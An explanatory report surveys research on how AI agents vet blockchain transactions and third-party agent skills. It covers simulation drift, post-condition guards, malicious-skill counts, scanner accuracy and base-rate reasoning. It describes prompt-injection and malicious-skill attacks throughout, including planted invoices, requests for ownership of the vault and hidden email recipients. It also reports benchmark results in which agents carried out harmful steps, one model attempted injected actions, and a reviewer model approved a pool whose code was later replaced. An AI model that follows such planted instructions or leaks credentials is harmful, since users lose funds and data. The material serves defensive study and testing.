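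The copy may also be wrong. Wallets usually get the chain's state from an outside data provider, and *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* warns that they have to trust this provider without verifying its data. The post suggests checking the data against cryptographic proofs and comparing answers from several nodes. Simulations also rely on guesses about some details of the block in which the transaction will run. In *WalletProbe*, Hu, He and Wang (2025) tested 39 browser extensions that serve as wallets or check transactions for them. Two popular wallets showed previews that depended on such guesses, and both stopped showing previews for these transactions after the researchers reported the problem.

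### State drift

Even a perfect simulation reflects only the chain's state when the check runs, but the transaction executes later. State drift is any change to that state between the check and execution. For example, other people's trades may move a price, an administrator may replace a contract's code, or a token's owner may raise its fee.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a user some ether to claim. The wallet's simulation showed a tiny payment coming in, but the attackers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later the user signed, and the transaction took 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. A new simulation just before signing would probably have shown the loss. Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh simulations this way and show which block each one is based on.

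Refreshing shortens the gap but can't close it. Hu and colleagues tested ten extensions with simulators, and all ten were exposed to changes made by earlier transactions in the same block. They call this an inherent limitation because the simulator can't take those transactions into account.

In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) measured how often drift affects ordinary transactions. They reran about 19 million transactions from Ethereum and 22 million from Base, a faster network built on top of it, on states up to 20 blocks older. The estimated gas changed for 13.9% of the Ethereum transactions and 46.0% of those on Base. Twenty blocks take about four minutes on Ethereum but only 40 seconds on Base, so the difference over equal times is larger.

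Gas is a crude measure, since a trade can use the same gas but return less money. The researchers also compared what the transactions wrote to storage. Even when they simulated DeFi transactions on Ethereum using the state at the start of each transaction's own block, only 68% of the values written matched those in the real run, on average. With a state five blocks (about a minute) older, the share was 52%. These figures count only storage locations that the transaction wrote to in both runs.

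Most of these differences are probably harmless, because every trade in a pool changes the balances that the next trade starts from. Heimbach and Babel counted every change, whether or not it caused a loss, so their figures don't measure how often drift hurts a caller. But the figures do show that an agent would cancel a large share of its honest trades if it cancelled every DeFi transaction whose result differed from the simulation, so it has to decide in advance which differences it will accept.

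### Asking a person to confirm

Many wallets show a preview and leave the decision to the user. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested how well this works with people who had used such wallets before. Each participant saw six simulated requests. One group saw a copy of MetaMask's standard screen (MetaMask is a popular wallet), and the other also saw a plain-language explanation and a colour-coded risk level. These additions raised accuracy from 67.9% to 84.2%.

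The published signing rates allow a comparison with other checkers. With the standard screen, people refused about 65% of the high-risk requests, an unlimited approval and a phishing attempt (recall), and about 40% of the low-risk ones (the false positive rate). With explanations, recall rose to 86% and the false positive rate fell to 11%.

These figures come from a simulation in which nobody could lose money. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, but the published percentages and several of the statistical tests fit a group of 103.

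An agent's developer could add a confirmation step with explanations of this kind, which would stop some bad requests. It would not help against changes after signing, because the person confirming judges the same preview as the agent.

### Checking the result inside the transaction

A post-condition is a check at the end of a transaction that cancels the whole transaction if it fails. Traders already use a simple one when they set a minimum amount to receive from a swap. But that minimum protects only one token in one swap, and an attacker could mislead an agent into setting it to zero.

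In Proof-Gated Signing, Ghosh derives post-conditions for the whole wallet from the owner's policy. The agent only proposes calls, while a separate program, the guard, holds the signing key. The wallet is a smart contract that can test the results.

In one of Ghosh's test cases, the attacker administers an upgradeable exchange pool. The pool processes trades fairly while the guard checks it, but the attacker replaces its code before the trade executes. The steps below use the test settings with made-up amounts.

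1. **Simulate.** The wallet pays 25,000 USDC and receives 9.97 WETH. At $1 and $2,500 each, the trade costs $75. The guard also confirms that the pool has no approval left over, that the wallet still owns its contracts, and that no money went to an unlisted recipient.
2. **Check the spending policy.** The policy allows a loss of 3% of the amount spent plus $25, and no more than $5,000 in total per session. Each price may be wrong by 0.5%, so a solver searches that range for prices at which the trade would break the policy. In the worst case the loss is about $325, well below the limit of $779.
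3. **Derive the post-conditions.** The wallet must pay no more than 25,000 USDC and receive at least 99% of the simulated amount, or 9.87 WETH. No other balance that the guard tracks may fall. The solver then looks for a result that meets these conditions but breaks the policy. The worst permitted result is a loss of about $573, so there is none, and the guard signs.
4. **Execute and compare.** The wallet contract records its balances, makes the trade, and tests the conditions. The replaced code keeps the USDC and pays nothing, so the second condition fails. The wallet cancels the transaction and keeps its 25,000 USDC, apart from the fee for the failed attempt.

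If the solver finds a violation in the third step, the guard tries again without the 1% tolerance. If that fails too, it refuses to sign and gives the agent the prices and amounts that caused the refusal. Ghosh acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code could check a policy this simple, and uses a solver mainly so that owners can add more complicated rules.

Ghosh proves that any transaction completed under this procedure satisfies the value policy, whatever happened on the chain after the check. The theorem assumes the solver has shown that every result meeting the post-conditions also satisfies the policy at every price in the assumed range. It holds because the wallet makes the calls and tests the results within a single transaction, so nobody can change anything in between, and a transaction that fails a test has no effect.

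The theorem holds even if the contract is malicious or its code changes. It concerns the effects of one transaction on one wallet, unlike formal verification of a whole contract.

The tests added a median of 41,100 gas to each transaction, about 46% more than without the guard. Ghosh estimates that the extra gas costs about a dollar with ether at $2,500 and a moderate fee. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide when it ran on a local copy of a chain, and it would be slower with a remote data provider.

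### What the theorem does not cover

A contract can still take money as long as each transaction stays within the policy. In one set of tests, a pool underpaid by about 1.8% on each of 20 to 30 swaps. The 3% limit allowed this, so only the session budget stopped the losses. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in nine of the ten cases, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. Because the budget resets with each session, the losses can resume in the next one.

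An attacker may also be able to exploit the 1% tolerance. Post-conditions are visible in the pending transaction, so a trader can see how much worse the result can get before the wallet cancels the transaction. In Ghosh's tests, the trader found no profitable way to use that margin, partly because the pool's fees were too high. In other markets, the agent's loss could approach 1% of what it receives, or about $250 in the example above.

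The guard can value only tokens it has a price for. It rejects transactions that move any other token, which is safe but makes it unsuitable for an agent that trades newly launched tokens. The theorem assumes that the listed tokens report balances accurately, and it does not cover collectibles or positions without a readable balance. Post-conditions also can't protect a deposit from theft after the transaction ends.

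Some permissions don't involve a transaction by the agent. With a permit, a wallet's owner signs a message off the chain, and whoever holds the message can later submit it to create an approval. The guard examines only transactions, so it misses permits, which is a serious gap. Scam Sniffer counted $83.85 million in phishing losses from 106,106 victims in 2025, with permits as the main type of signature. The largest theft, of $6.5 million, also used a permit. An agent's developers have to block such signatures or check them separately.

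Finally, the policy may be wrong. If the owner sets the loss limit at 30% instead of 3%, the solver will correctly prove that a terrible trade satisfies the policy. The assumed price range can also be wrong. And if the agent can get the signing key, it can bypass the guard entirely.

### How the system performed in 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on 140 harmful and 120 benign scripted scenarios, made up of ten variants each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest task. The wallet held about $1.85 million in test tokens. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, an attacker gained more than a dollar, the wallet's money was destroyed, or the company's vault changed owner. This definition does not refer to the policy, so the guard could not score well just by following its own rules.

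| Defence | Harm prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Value lost to attackers or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list of allowed contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system, without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

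Simulation with the policy prevented 81 of the 140 harmful scenarios, and the full system prevented 131. The difference is the 50 scenarios with drift, all of which simulation missed. The full system cancelled 40 of these on the chain, and in the other ten the attacker found no way to profit without violating the post-conditions. Both versions prevented 81 (90%) of the 90 attacks without drift. Post-conditions would therefore help an agent that rarely meets hostile drift much less than they helped in this test.

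The fixed list did better than simulation because most of the attacks used contracts that were not on it, and it blocks those automatically. It stopped the replaced pool only because that pool was not listed, and Ghosh notes that an upgradeable contract on the list would have been just as dangerous. The list also blocked a sixth of the honest tasks, including every swap on an unlisted honest pool.

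Checking the payee's balance matters because the payer's balance can look correct even when a payment goes wrong. In one type of attack, the owner of a token raised its transfer fee after the simulation. The wallet sent the intended amount, but the payee received only 10% to 70% of it. Without a post-condition on the payee's balance, all ten of these attacks succeeded. An independent audit had found that the first version of the system made a related mistake by crediting the amount sent instead of the amount received.

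All three benign tasks that the full system refused were large swaps that moved the price considerably. It refused more in longer sessions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 benign transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Four of the refusals were correct, because those transactions would have failed anyway. The other 13 were false alarms, a rate of 6.6%. Ordinary trading costs caused nine of them by using up the session budget. When the pools' prices drifted from the guard's fixed prices, only 155 of the 200 passed.

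These results come from one author, who designed both the system and the attacks. Three of the attack types deliberately target the system's weak points, and one exposed the mistake in crediting payments, but nobody else has supplied attacks to test it. Ghosh used simplified contracts and did not replay any real exploits. A second run of all 1,300 tests gave identical results, which shows that the software is consistent but not that it would work as well elsewhere.

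The 95% confidence interval of 88% to 97% for the full system is also too narrow as a guide to other attacks. It treats the 140 scenarios as independent, but variants of the same attack nearly always had the same outcome. The system prevented every variant of 13 of the 14 attack types but failed on nine of the ten variants of the other type, slow drains. A test with a larger share of slow drains would have produced a lower score.

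### Giving the simulation to a model

An agent's developer might instead have a second model review each transaction. Ghosh tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model received the user's task and the decoded calls, and returned "allow" or "deny". In a second test, it also received the simulated effects.

The model stopped 58.3% of the attacks in both tests, but the simulation changed which ones it stopped. The full system stopped 93.3% on the same scenarios.

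| Type of attack | Stopped without simulation | Stopped with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pool that pays out 1% of its quote | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap with no minimum, exposed to price manipulation | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pool whose owner later replaces the code | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The simulation exposed the fake pool by showing that the wallet received almost nothing, but it made the pool with replaceable code look safe. That preview was accurate when the simulator made it, and the model's approvals rose from two in five to five in five. Ghosh considers this the central finding for overseeing agents, because a clean simulation can make a reviewer more confident about a state that will no longer exist. With only five cases, some of the change may be due to chance.

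The simulation also raised the share of benign scenarios the model approved from 85% to 98%. A developer can keep that benefit by giving the model the simulation's result along with information about what could make it out of date, such as who can replace the code and how soon.

Ghosh describes the model reviewer and the guard as complementary, because the model can object to a risk before any harm is visible. Without the simulation, the model flagged every swap that had no minimum amount. But on these 120 scenarios, combining the two would not have prevented any more attacks than the guard alone, because the guard missed only slow drains and the model missed all of those too. The test used one Claude model and one set of instructions, so another reviewer might do better.

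### Agents operating the wallet

In a final experiment, Ghosh let Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku operate the wallet themselves. Each model carried out ten tasks, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained a prompt injection, which is text planted where the agent will read it, to change what the agent does. Examples were an invoice with a false address and a governance post with a request for ownership of the vault.

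Both models ignored the false invoice and an advertisement for a fake pool. Opus also declined a fraudulent token giveaway and the request for the vault. Haiku reported trying to act on both, but a safety filter in the software running the agents blocked its attempts before they reached the guard. When a price quote included an instruction to pay an extra fee, Opus made the swap without paying the fee and Haiku abandoned the task.

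Both models proposed depositing ether in a fake bridge described in some documentation. The guard blocked the deposit because the wallet would have received nothing in return. It would block a deposit to a real bridge for the same reason, since the matching tokens arrive on another chain. To use real bridges, the owner has to list them as permitted, and the protection then depends on the list being accurate.

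Only 12 episodes in the experiment contained an injection, which is too few to give failure rates. Ghosh also told the models that the chain was a research test, which may have made them more careful than in ordinary use.

### Post-conditions in other systems

The wallet contract in Proof-Gated Signing has to do the testing because Ethereum has no general rule that ties a transaction to its expected result. A forum proposal, *EIP-draft*, explains that users commit to a call's data, not its outcome.

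Stacks, another blockchain, has post-conditions built into its rules. In an example from its documentation, a user agrees to donate 5 STX, the chain's currency, to a contract that tries to take 100. The network compares the result with the declared amount and cancels the transaction, so the user loses only the fee. According to Stacks, an application's developer normally sets these conditions and the wallet displays them. A dishonest developer could declare a transfer of 100 STX, so an agent dealing with a stranger's application should write its own conditions.

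*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a similar draft proposal for Ethereum, would let a contract inspect all the changes a transaction has made to balances, storage and code, and reject the outcome. A guard could then test for changes it was not already tracking, such as an approval that never appeared in the simulation.

Agents face the same gap between check and action outside blockchains, usually without a way to cancel the result. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel and office software. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as though it had not changed. The study tried rewriting the instructions, monitoring the agent for risky sequences, and combining the check and the action into a single tool. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a weakness from 12%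 to 8%. The combined tool also cut the time between check and action from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. This gives an attacker much less time, but the agent will still act on old information if something changes in that interval.

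## How agents act on third-party code in the middle of a task

Agents that don't use blockchains also run third-party code, often as agent skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, with instructions for a task such as summarising a spreadsheet. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. When a task calls for the skill, the agent loads the instructions and follows them, running any scripts they call for. Skills first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and other agents soon adopted the format. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP, a public hub for sharing skills, indexes over four million skill files.

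An agent has to judge a skill much as it judges a contract, but a malicious skill can reach more. A contract can take only what a wallet sends or approves, while a skill can use the user's files, passwords and internet connection, in most cases without anyone having to check it first (Gao, Liu and He, *RuntimeTickets*, 2026). Skills also normally have no equivalent of a post-condition, so the agent can't take back a password it has sent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that in Claude Code, a skill's list of "allowed tools" lets the agent use those tools without asking the user but doesn't stop it from using others.

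The agent is supposed to obey the same text it has to judge. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that software for running skills typically passes SKILL.md to the model as though the user had written it. Comments in a contract can mislead an agent, but they aren't instructions for its current task.

Gao, Liu and He give the example of a skill that drafts a report and emails it to the recipient the user named. A malicious version does the same and also emails that recipient a file of the user's credentials. Sending an email is a normal step for this skill and the address is correct, so the agent can recognise the harm only by comparing what it is about to send with what the user asked for.

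### How common malicious skills are

The most thorough count of malicious skills is in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. Pattern rules and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious while running, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single actor, who used templates to impersonate well-known brands, accounted for 54% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157.

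The true number could be higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and 1.9% were attacks they had missed. That implies about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130. Another 93% of the re-examined candidates contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, and it is unclear how many of those would have done harm.

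It could also be lower. Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and found malicious intent in only 95. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 either risky without malicious intent or too ambiguous to classify. The removals don't settle the disagreement, since a registry has good reason to remove a dangerous skill even if its author meant no harm.

Neither figure covers ClawHub, the hub for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The security company Antiy has counted at least 1,184 malicious skills there, according to Gao, Liu and He. Such totals can include many copies. Yang, Ying and colleagues removed the duplicates from a different collection of 703 malicious skills and were left with 193.

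### The same model as reviewer and as worker

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tested whether agents resist malicious skills while doing ordinary work. It used 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding a harmful step to popular benign skills. The user's request was always innocent. In one task, the user asked for a status email, and a template inside the skill added a hidden recipient. All tasks ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and addresses, and the researchers defined in advance what evidence would count as a successful attack.

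Scanners first reviewed the packages without running them. GPT-5.4-mini, with a prompt written for this purpose, flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills (88%) and 2 of the 50 benign ones (4%). The best earlier scanner, which also used a language model, flagged 50 malicious skills and 4 benign ones. A rule-based scanner from Cisco flagged 26 malicious and 5 benign. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with antivirus software, flagged none, probably because the harm came from the skills' instructions to the agent and not from known malicious files.

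The researchers then gave the skills to agents carrying out a user's request that did not mention security. Some agents ran in a minimal scaffold with a few basic tools, others in a full one such as OpenAI's Codex CLI or Claude Code. The researchers counted an attack as blocked only if the agent reached the harmful step and then refused, gave a warning or made the step harmless.

| Model | Scaffold | Harmful step carried out | Blocked | Neither, or unclear |
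|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 | 8 |
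| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 11 |

GPT-5.4-mini had flagged 80 of the malicious packages as a reviewer, but it blocked none of the attacks in the minimal scaffold and only two in Codex CLI. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that blocked more attacks than it carried out, but even in Claude Code it failed in 33 tasks.

The last column explains much of the difference between scaffolds, because many agents in the minimal one never reached the harmful step or left no evidence of having taken it. Among the tasks in which Sonnet either blocked the attack or carried it out, it blocked 30 of 47 (64%) in the minimal scaffold and 56 of 89 (63%) in Claude Code. Sonnet was therefore about as careful in both, and mainly reached the harmful step more often in Claude Code. Zhuang and colleagues instead read the rise from 30 blocks to 56 as a sign of more active defence in Claude Code.

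Agents did best against hidden instructions and concealed text, and worst when the harmful step changed system settings, altered the agent's own configuration or connected it to an outside service. Such changes look like the normal setup work that many legitimate skills require.

The models' caution rarely led them to refuse benign tasks. Sonnet refused 5 of the 50 in the minimal scaffold and none in Claude Code, and the other models refused none in either.

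Zhuang and colleagues also tested Sonnet in Claude Code with the standing preferences of an impatient developer who dislikes confirmations and security advice. It blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, which the researchers consider a material change. But successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and differences this small in a single run may be due to chance.

### What the gap shows

GPT-5.4-mini flagged 80 of the 91 malicious packages when asked to assess them, but in Codex CLI, where it was asked to do something else, it followed the package's instructions and carried out the harmful step in 64 tasks. It must therefore have done both for at least 53 packages (80 + 64 − 91), so a lack of ability alone can't explain its failures in those cases.

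The comparison doesn't show which difference between the two jobs matters most. The reviewer's prompt was based on attacks observed against OpenClaw and on experts' analysis of how a skill might do harm. The same team designed the attacks in this test, so the prompt may work better here than on a stranger's skill. The reviewer was also given the skill's files to examine, while a working agent may open only those it needs. A flag also doesn't prove that the reviewer found the harmful step. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the working agent the reviewer's prompt, or give the reviewer a more general one. They would also have to repeat the comparison with other models, since only GPT-5.4-mini did both jobs.

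Other evidence suggests that agents seldom consider whether a skill's instructions are safe while working on a task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examined 5,629 runs by two coding agents, Gemini and Qwen. The agents avoided the planted harmful step in 843 runs but described it as unsafe in only 112. In many of the others, they skipped it as irrelevant to the task or mentioned it and moved on. An agent that skips a harmful step because it seems irrelevant may well carry it out when it seems useful.

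An agent can also notice a threat without refusing the task. In a small preliminary test by Chen, Ji and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the danger in about 69% of runs with malicious skills but seldom refused outright. However, it leaked a planted credential in only one of 150 runs, so it usually left out the dangerous part. The researchers detected these mentions by searching for words such as "malicious" and "credential", a rough measure of what a model has understood.

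Developers can make use of the gap without knowing its cause. They can have a model review each skill in a separate session before installation, and use ordinary software to block the skills the model rejects. The working agent then never sees those skills, so it can't rationalize using them.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in AgentTrap. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is safer than Sonnet 4.6 as an agent, especially in resisting prompt injection, and calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of such attacks. Nobody seems to have published AgentTrap scores for these models, but two studies from October 2026 test similar failures.

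*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks from banking, law and consulting in a shared workspace with hundreds of files. In 120 of the 180 tasks, an attacker had planted instructions or scripts among the files. In the other 60, the user unknowingly asked the agent to run an attacker's script. The table gives the number of successful attacks for six of the models, calculated from the published percentages.

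| Model | Planted in the workspace (120 tasks) | Script the user asked for (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 40 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 60 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted every planted attack, although Sonnet read the planted text in only 88 of the 120 tasks and Astra in 59. Both did far worse when the user had asked for the script. Their resistance to strangers' instructions evidently didn't extend to strangers' code that the user had approved. A user who installs a skill gives similar approval, so the results for requested scripts are probably a better guide to how agents treat skills than the prompt-injection scores are.

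Attacks typically succeeded because the agent ran the script without reading it. When the script was a compiled program, some agents tried to inspect it, failed, and ran it anyway. They should have treated its safety as "undetermined", as with a contract whose source is unpublished. Opus 5 checked unfamiliar programs more thoroughly before running them, and only 7 of the 60 scripts succeeded against it. All 180 tasks contained an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often Opus 5 would refuse a harmless script. Each model attempted each task only once.

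Results were much better in *SkillLifeBench* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026). In 60 of its tasks, a skill was outdated, replaced or no longer approved. The agent could look up which versions were approved and which one was loaded, then switch to a safe version. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 58 of the 60 tasks without doing the harm the researchers were testing for. In APEX-Harm, by contrast, all 60 of the scripts that users asked it to run had succeeded against it. Sonnet 5 completed 53 of the SkillLifeBench tasks without doing the harm, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 34.

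The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but Sol's scores probably contrast partly because SkillLifeBench gives the agent records to check. Comparing a version with an approved list is easier than working out from the code whether a script is dangerous. A hub or an employer can supply such a list, but someone still has to decide which versions to approve.

Users can't rely on the finished work to reveal an attack. Across the 14 models in SkillLifeBench, agents achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's in 103 of 840 runs with an altered skill. In APEX-Harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash did the best work of the 12 models, but a third of the attacks on it succeeded.

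### What scanners miss

If agents judge skills better before a task than during it, it matters how good that earlier review can be. Static analysis is fast enough to cover a whole hub. Chen, Ji and colleagues built SkillsMetric, a tool that scores a skill on features such as suspicious commands, unusual data and code that sends file contents over the network. They tested it on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones, and made most of the malicious ones by adding attacks to real skills.

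The tool found 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate varied greatly by type of attack. It found 26 of the 28 that stole data, 5 of the 12 that relied on prompt injection, and none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. A script that deletes a folder uses the same commands whether it is cleaning up or doing damage, and prompt injection in plain language may involve no suspicious code.

This second weakness is serious because much of the harm is in the text. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 flaws in 157 malicious skills, and 84% of those flaws were in SKILL.md. Chen, Ji and colleagues assume that malicious logic typically sits in the accompanying scripts. Liu and colleagues' figure is better evidence because they measured the share, though one prolific actor's templates may have affected it.

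Many scanners on public hubs now use language models, which can read the text. Some warn so often that their warnings are of little use. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected the reports on about 84,000 ClawHub skills and found that SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, advised against installing 45.8% of them. Scanners also disagree. Gao, Liu and He cite a comparison in which all five scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.12% of cases.

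Yang, Ying and colleagues then tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best was skill-vetter, itself an agent skill, running on the small open model Qwen3.6. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. With GPT-5.4, it missed slightly fewer malicious skills but flagged 31% of the benign ones. Changing the model can therefore affect a scanner's false alarm rate more than its recall. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner raised no false alarms but found only 7% of the malicious skills.

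Skill-vetter, run with three models, missed malicious skills 177 times in total. In 151 of those cases, it detected the malicious behavior but dismissed it as harmless or outside its task. Schefold found a similar error in models reading contracts. An agent should therefore check a scanner's findings as well as its verdict.

The scanners raised false alarms largely because they ignored what a skill was for. More than a third of the false alarms concerned access to credentials or local data. One skill for making phone calls, for example, was flagged because it sent its access key to the service that had issued it. Yang, Ying and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address both kinds of error, which improved its average score in eight of nine test settings.

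### Combining static, dynamic and model-based evidence

A scanner can also run the skill in a sandbox and observe what it does. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) combines three methods. Static rules first search the files for suspicious patterns. An agent then tries out the skill in a sandbox, skipping unsafe actions but recording them. Finally, a group of language models assesses the evidence and gives a verdict. The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills that they had not used to develop it.

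| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Content, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

The full system found 85% of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of the 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner found 91% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 55% of the benign ones. When Truong-Le and colleagues switched on the scanner's optional language model, using a small version of Qwen, the scanner found 85% and wrongly flagged 67%.

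With static findings alone, the models too rarely called a skill malicious, and recall fell by almost half. The sandbox record helped most, but perhaps not only because it showed what the skill did when run. The agent in the sandbox was Claude Opus 4.8, which was told to treat the skill as untrusted and to explain which steps it refused. Versions of Qwen gave the verdicts. The record therefore included the assessment of a second, probably stronger, model, and the test can't separate the value of that assessment from the value of running the skill.

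Each skill also ran only once in the sandbox, for at most five minutes. A skill that waits for a certain date or a real credential might do nothing in that time. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills written with this system in mind. They also took the benign labels from public collections, so some of the five skills counted as false alarms could have been flagged correctly.

Even an accurate review happens before the agent knows what the user will ask for, so in the example of the emailed report, a reviewer can't check the message against the user's task. In the system that Gao, Liu and He propose, a language model drafts rules from the user's request before the agent starts, setting what data the agent may send, how much and to whom. Ordinary software then checks each outgoing message against these rules during the task. As with the wallet guard in Proof-Gated Signing, nothing written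 in the skill can change the rules once the task has begun.

In tests on pairs of malicious and benign skills, the check on outgoing messages stopped every attempted attack and blocked no benign run, while a fixed list of permitted addresses let 75% of the attacks through. The tests covered only attacks that send data out. The check would miss a skill that deletes the user's files, as SkillsMetric did, because such a skill sends nothing.

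## From an uncertain verdict to a decision

Almost any checker will sometimes clear malicious code and flag safe code. Its verdict gives an agent a probability that the code is safe, and the agent must still decide whether to act, refuse, risk less money or ask a person. That decision depends on the checker's error rates, how common malicious code is, and what the agent could gain or lose.

### Bayes' rule

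Bayes' rule turns error rates into the probability that a particular item is malicious. Let p be the share of all items that are malicious (the base rate), r the checker's recall and f its false positive rate. Then:

- P(malicious, if flagged) = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
- P(malicious, if cleared) = p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The numerator of each fraction is the share of all items that are both malicious and given that verdict, and the denominator is the share of all items given that verdict.

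As an illustration, take r = 80/91 (88%) and f = 2/50 (4%), the rates of the model that reviewed agent skills for Zhuang and colleagues, and p = 0.16%, the share of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found in two registries. Among 100,000 items, the checker would give these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 141 | 19 | 160 |
| Safe | 3,994 | 95,846 | 99,840 |
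| Total | 4,135 | 95,865 | 100,000 |

About 0.02% of cleared items are malicious (19 of 95,865), and only 3.4% of flagged items are (141 of 4,135). If half of all items were malicious, as in a market full of scams, 11% of cleared items and 96% of flagged items would be malicious. A flagged item in the first case is therefore less likely to be malicious than a cleared item in the second.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of malicious items for each safe one. With these error rates, a clearance divides the odds by about 8 and a flag multiplies them by about 22, whatever the base rate.

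People often overlook the base rate when they judge such results. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop responding. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

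Liu and colleagues had the same problem with real skills, confirming only 3.7% of those their first screening flagged. When they used static analysis alone, at most 1.1% of the flags were right.

The borrowed rates come from small samples. The 95% confidence intervals run from 80% to 93% for recall and from 1% to 13% for the false positive rate. Varying only the false positive rate across its interval would put the 3.4% anywhere between about 1% and 11%. Zhuang and colleagues also balanced their malicious skills across 16 kinds of harm instead of matching how often each occurs, so recall on a real marketplace could differ.

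Other checkers are much less informative. Truong-Le and colleagues tested YARA, which matches files against written patterns. It flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 49 of 60 benign ones. Its recall of 91% is higher than the 88% in the example, but a flag raises the odds that a skill is malicious by a factor of only 1.1, and a clearance only halves them.

### From a probability to a choice

Suppose calling a contract earns G if the contract is safe and loses L if it is malicious, and let q be the probability that it is malicious. The call is profitable on average if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, which means q must be below G / (G + L).

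If an agent stands to gain $20 and lose $10,000, acting is worthwhile only when the chance that the item is malicious is below 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. When 0.16% of all items are malicious, a cleared item is well below that limit, and acting on it earns about $18 on average. A flagged item has a 3.4% chance of being malicious, which is far above the limit. If half of all items are malicious, even a cleared item is too risky unless the potential loss is less than about $159. With $10,000 at risk, a clearance is enough only if fewer than about 1.6% of all items are malicious.

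At the 0.16% base rate, an agent that checked nothing would make about $4 per proposed call. An agent that used the checker would make about $17, after accounting for the honest calls it refuses. The checker is worth using even though 29 out of 30 flags are wrong, because a wrong flag costs $20 and a missed attack costs $10,000.

The amount exposed is everything the item could take, including any tokens the wallet has approved. The loss from a skill that can read passwords may be impossible to estimate. The rule also treats one loss of $10,000 as no worse than 500 missed gains of $20, so an owner who can't afford the loss should set a lower limit.

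### Many small risks

A risk of 0.02% adds up if the agent takes it often. Over 1,000 calls to different contracts, the chance of at least one harmful call is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or about 18%.

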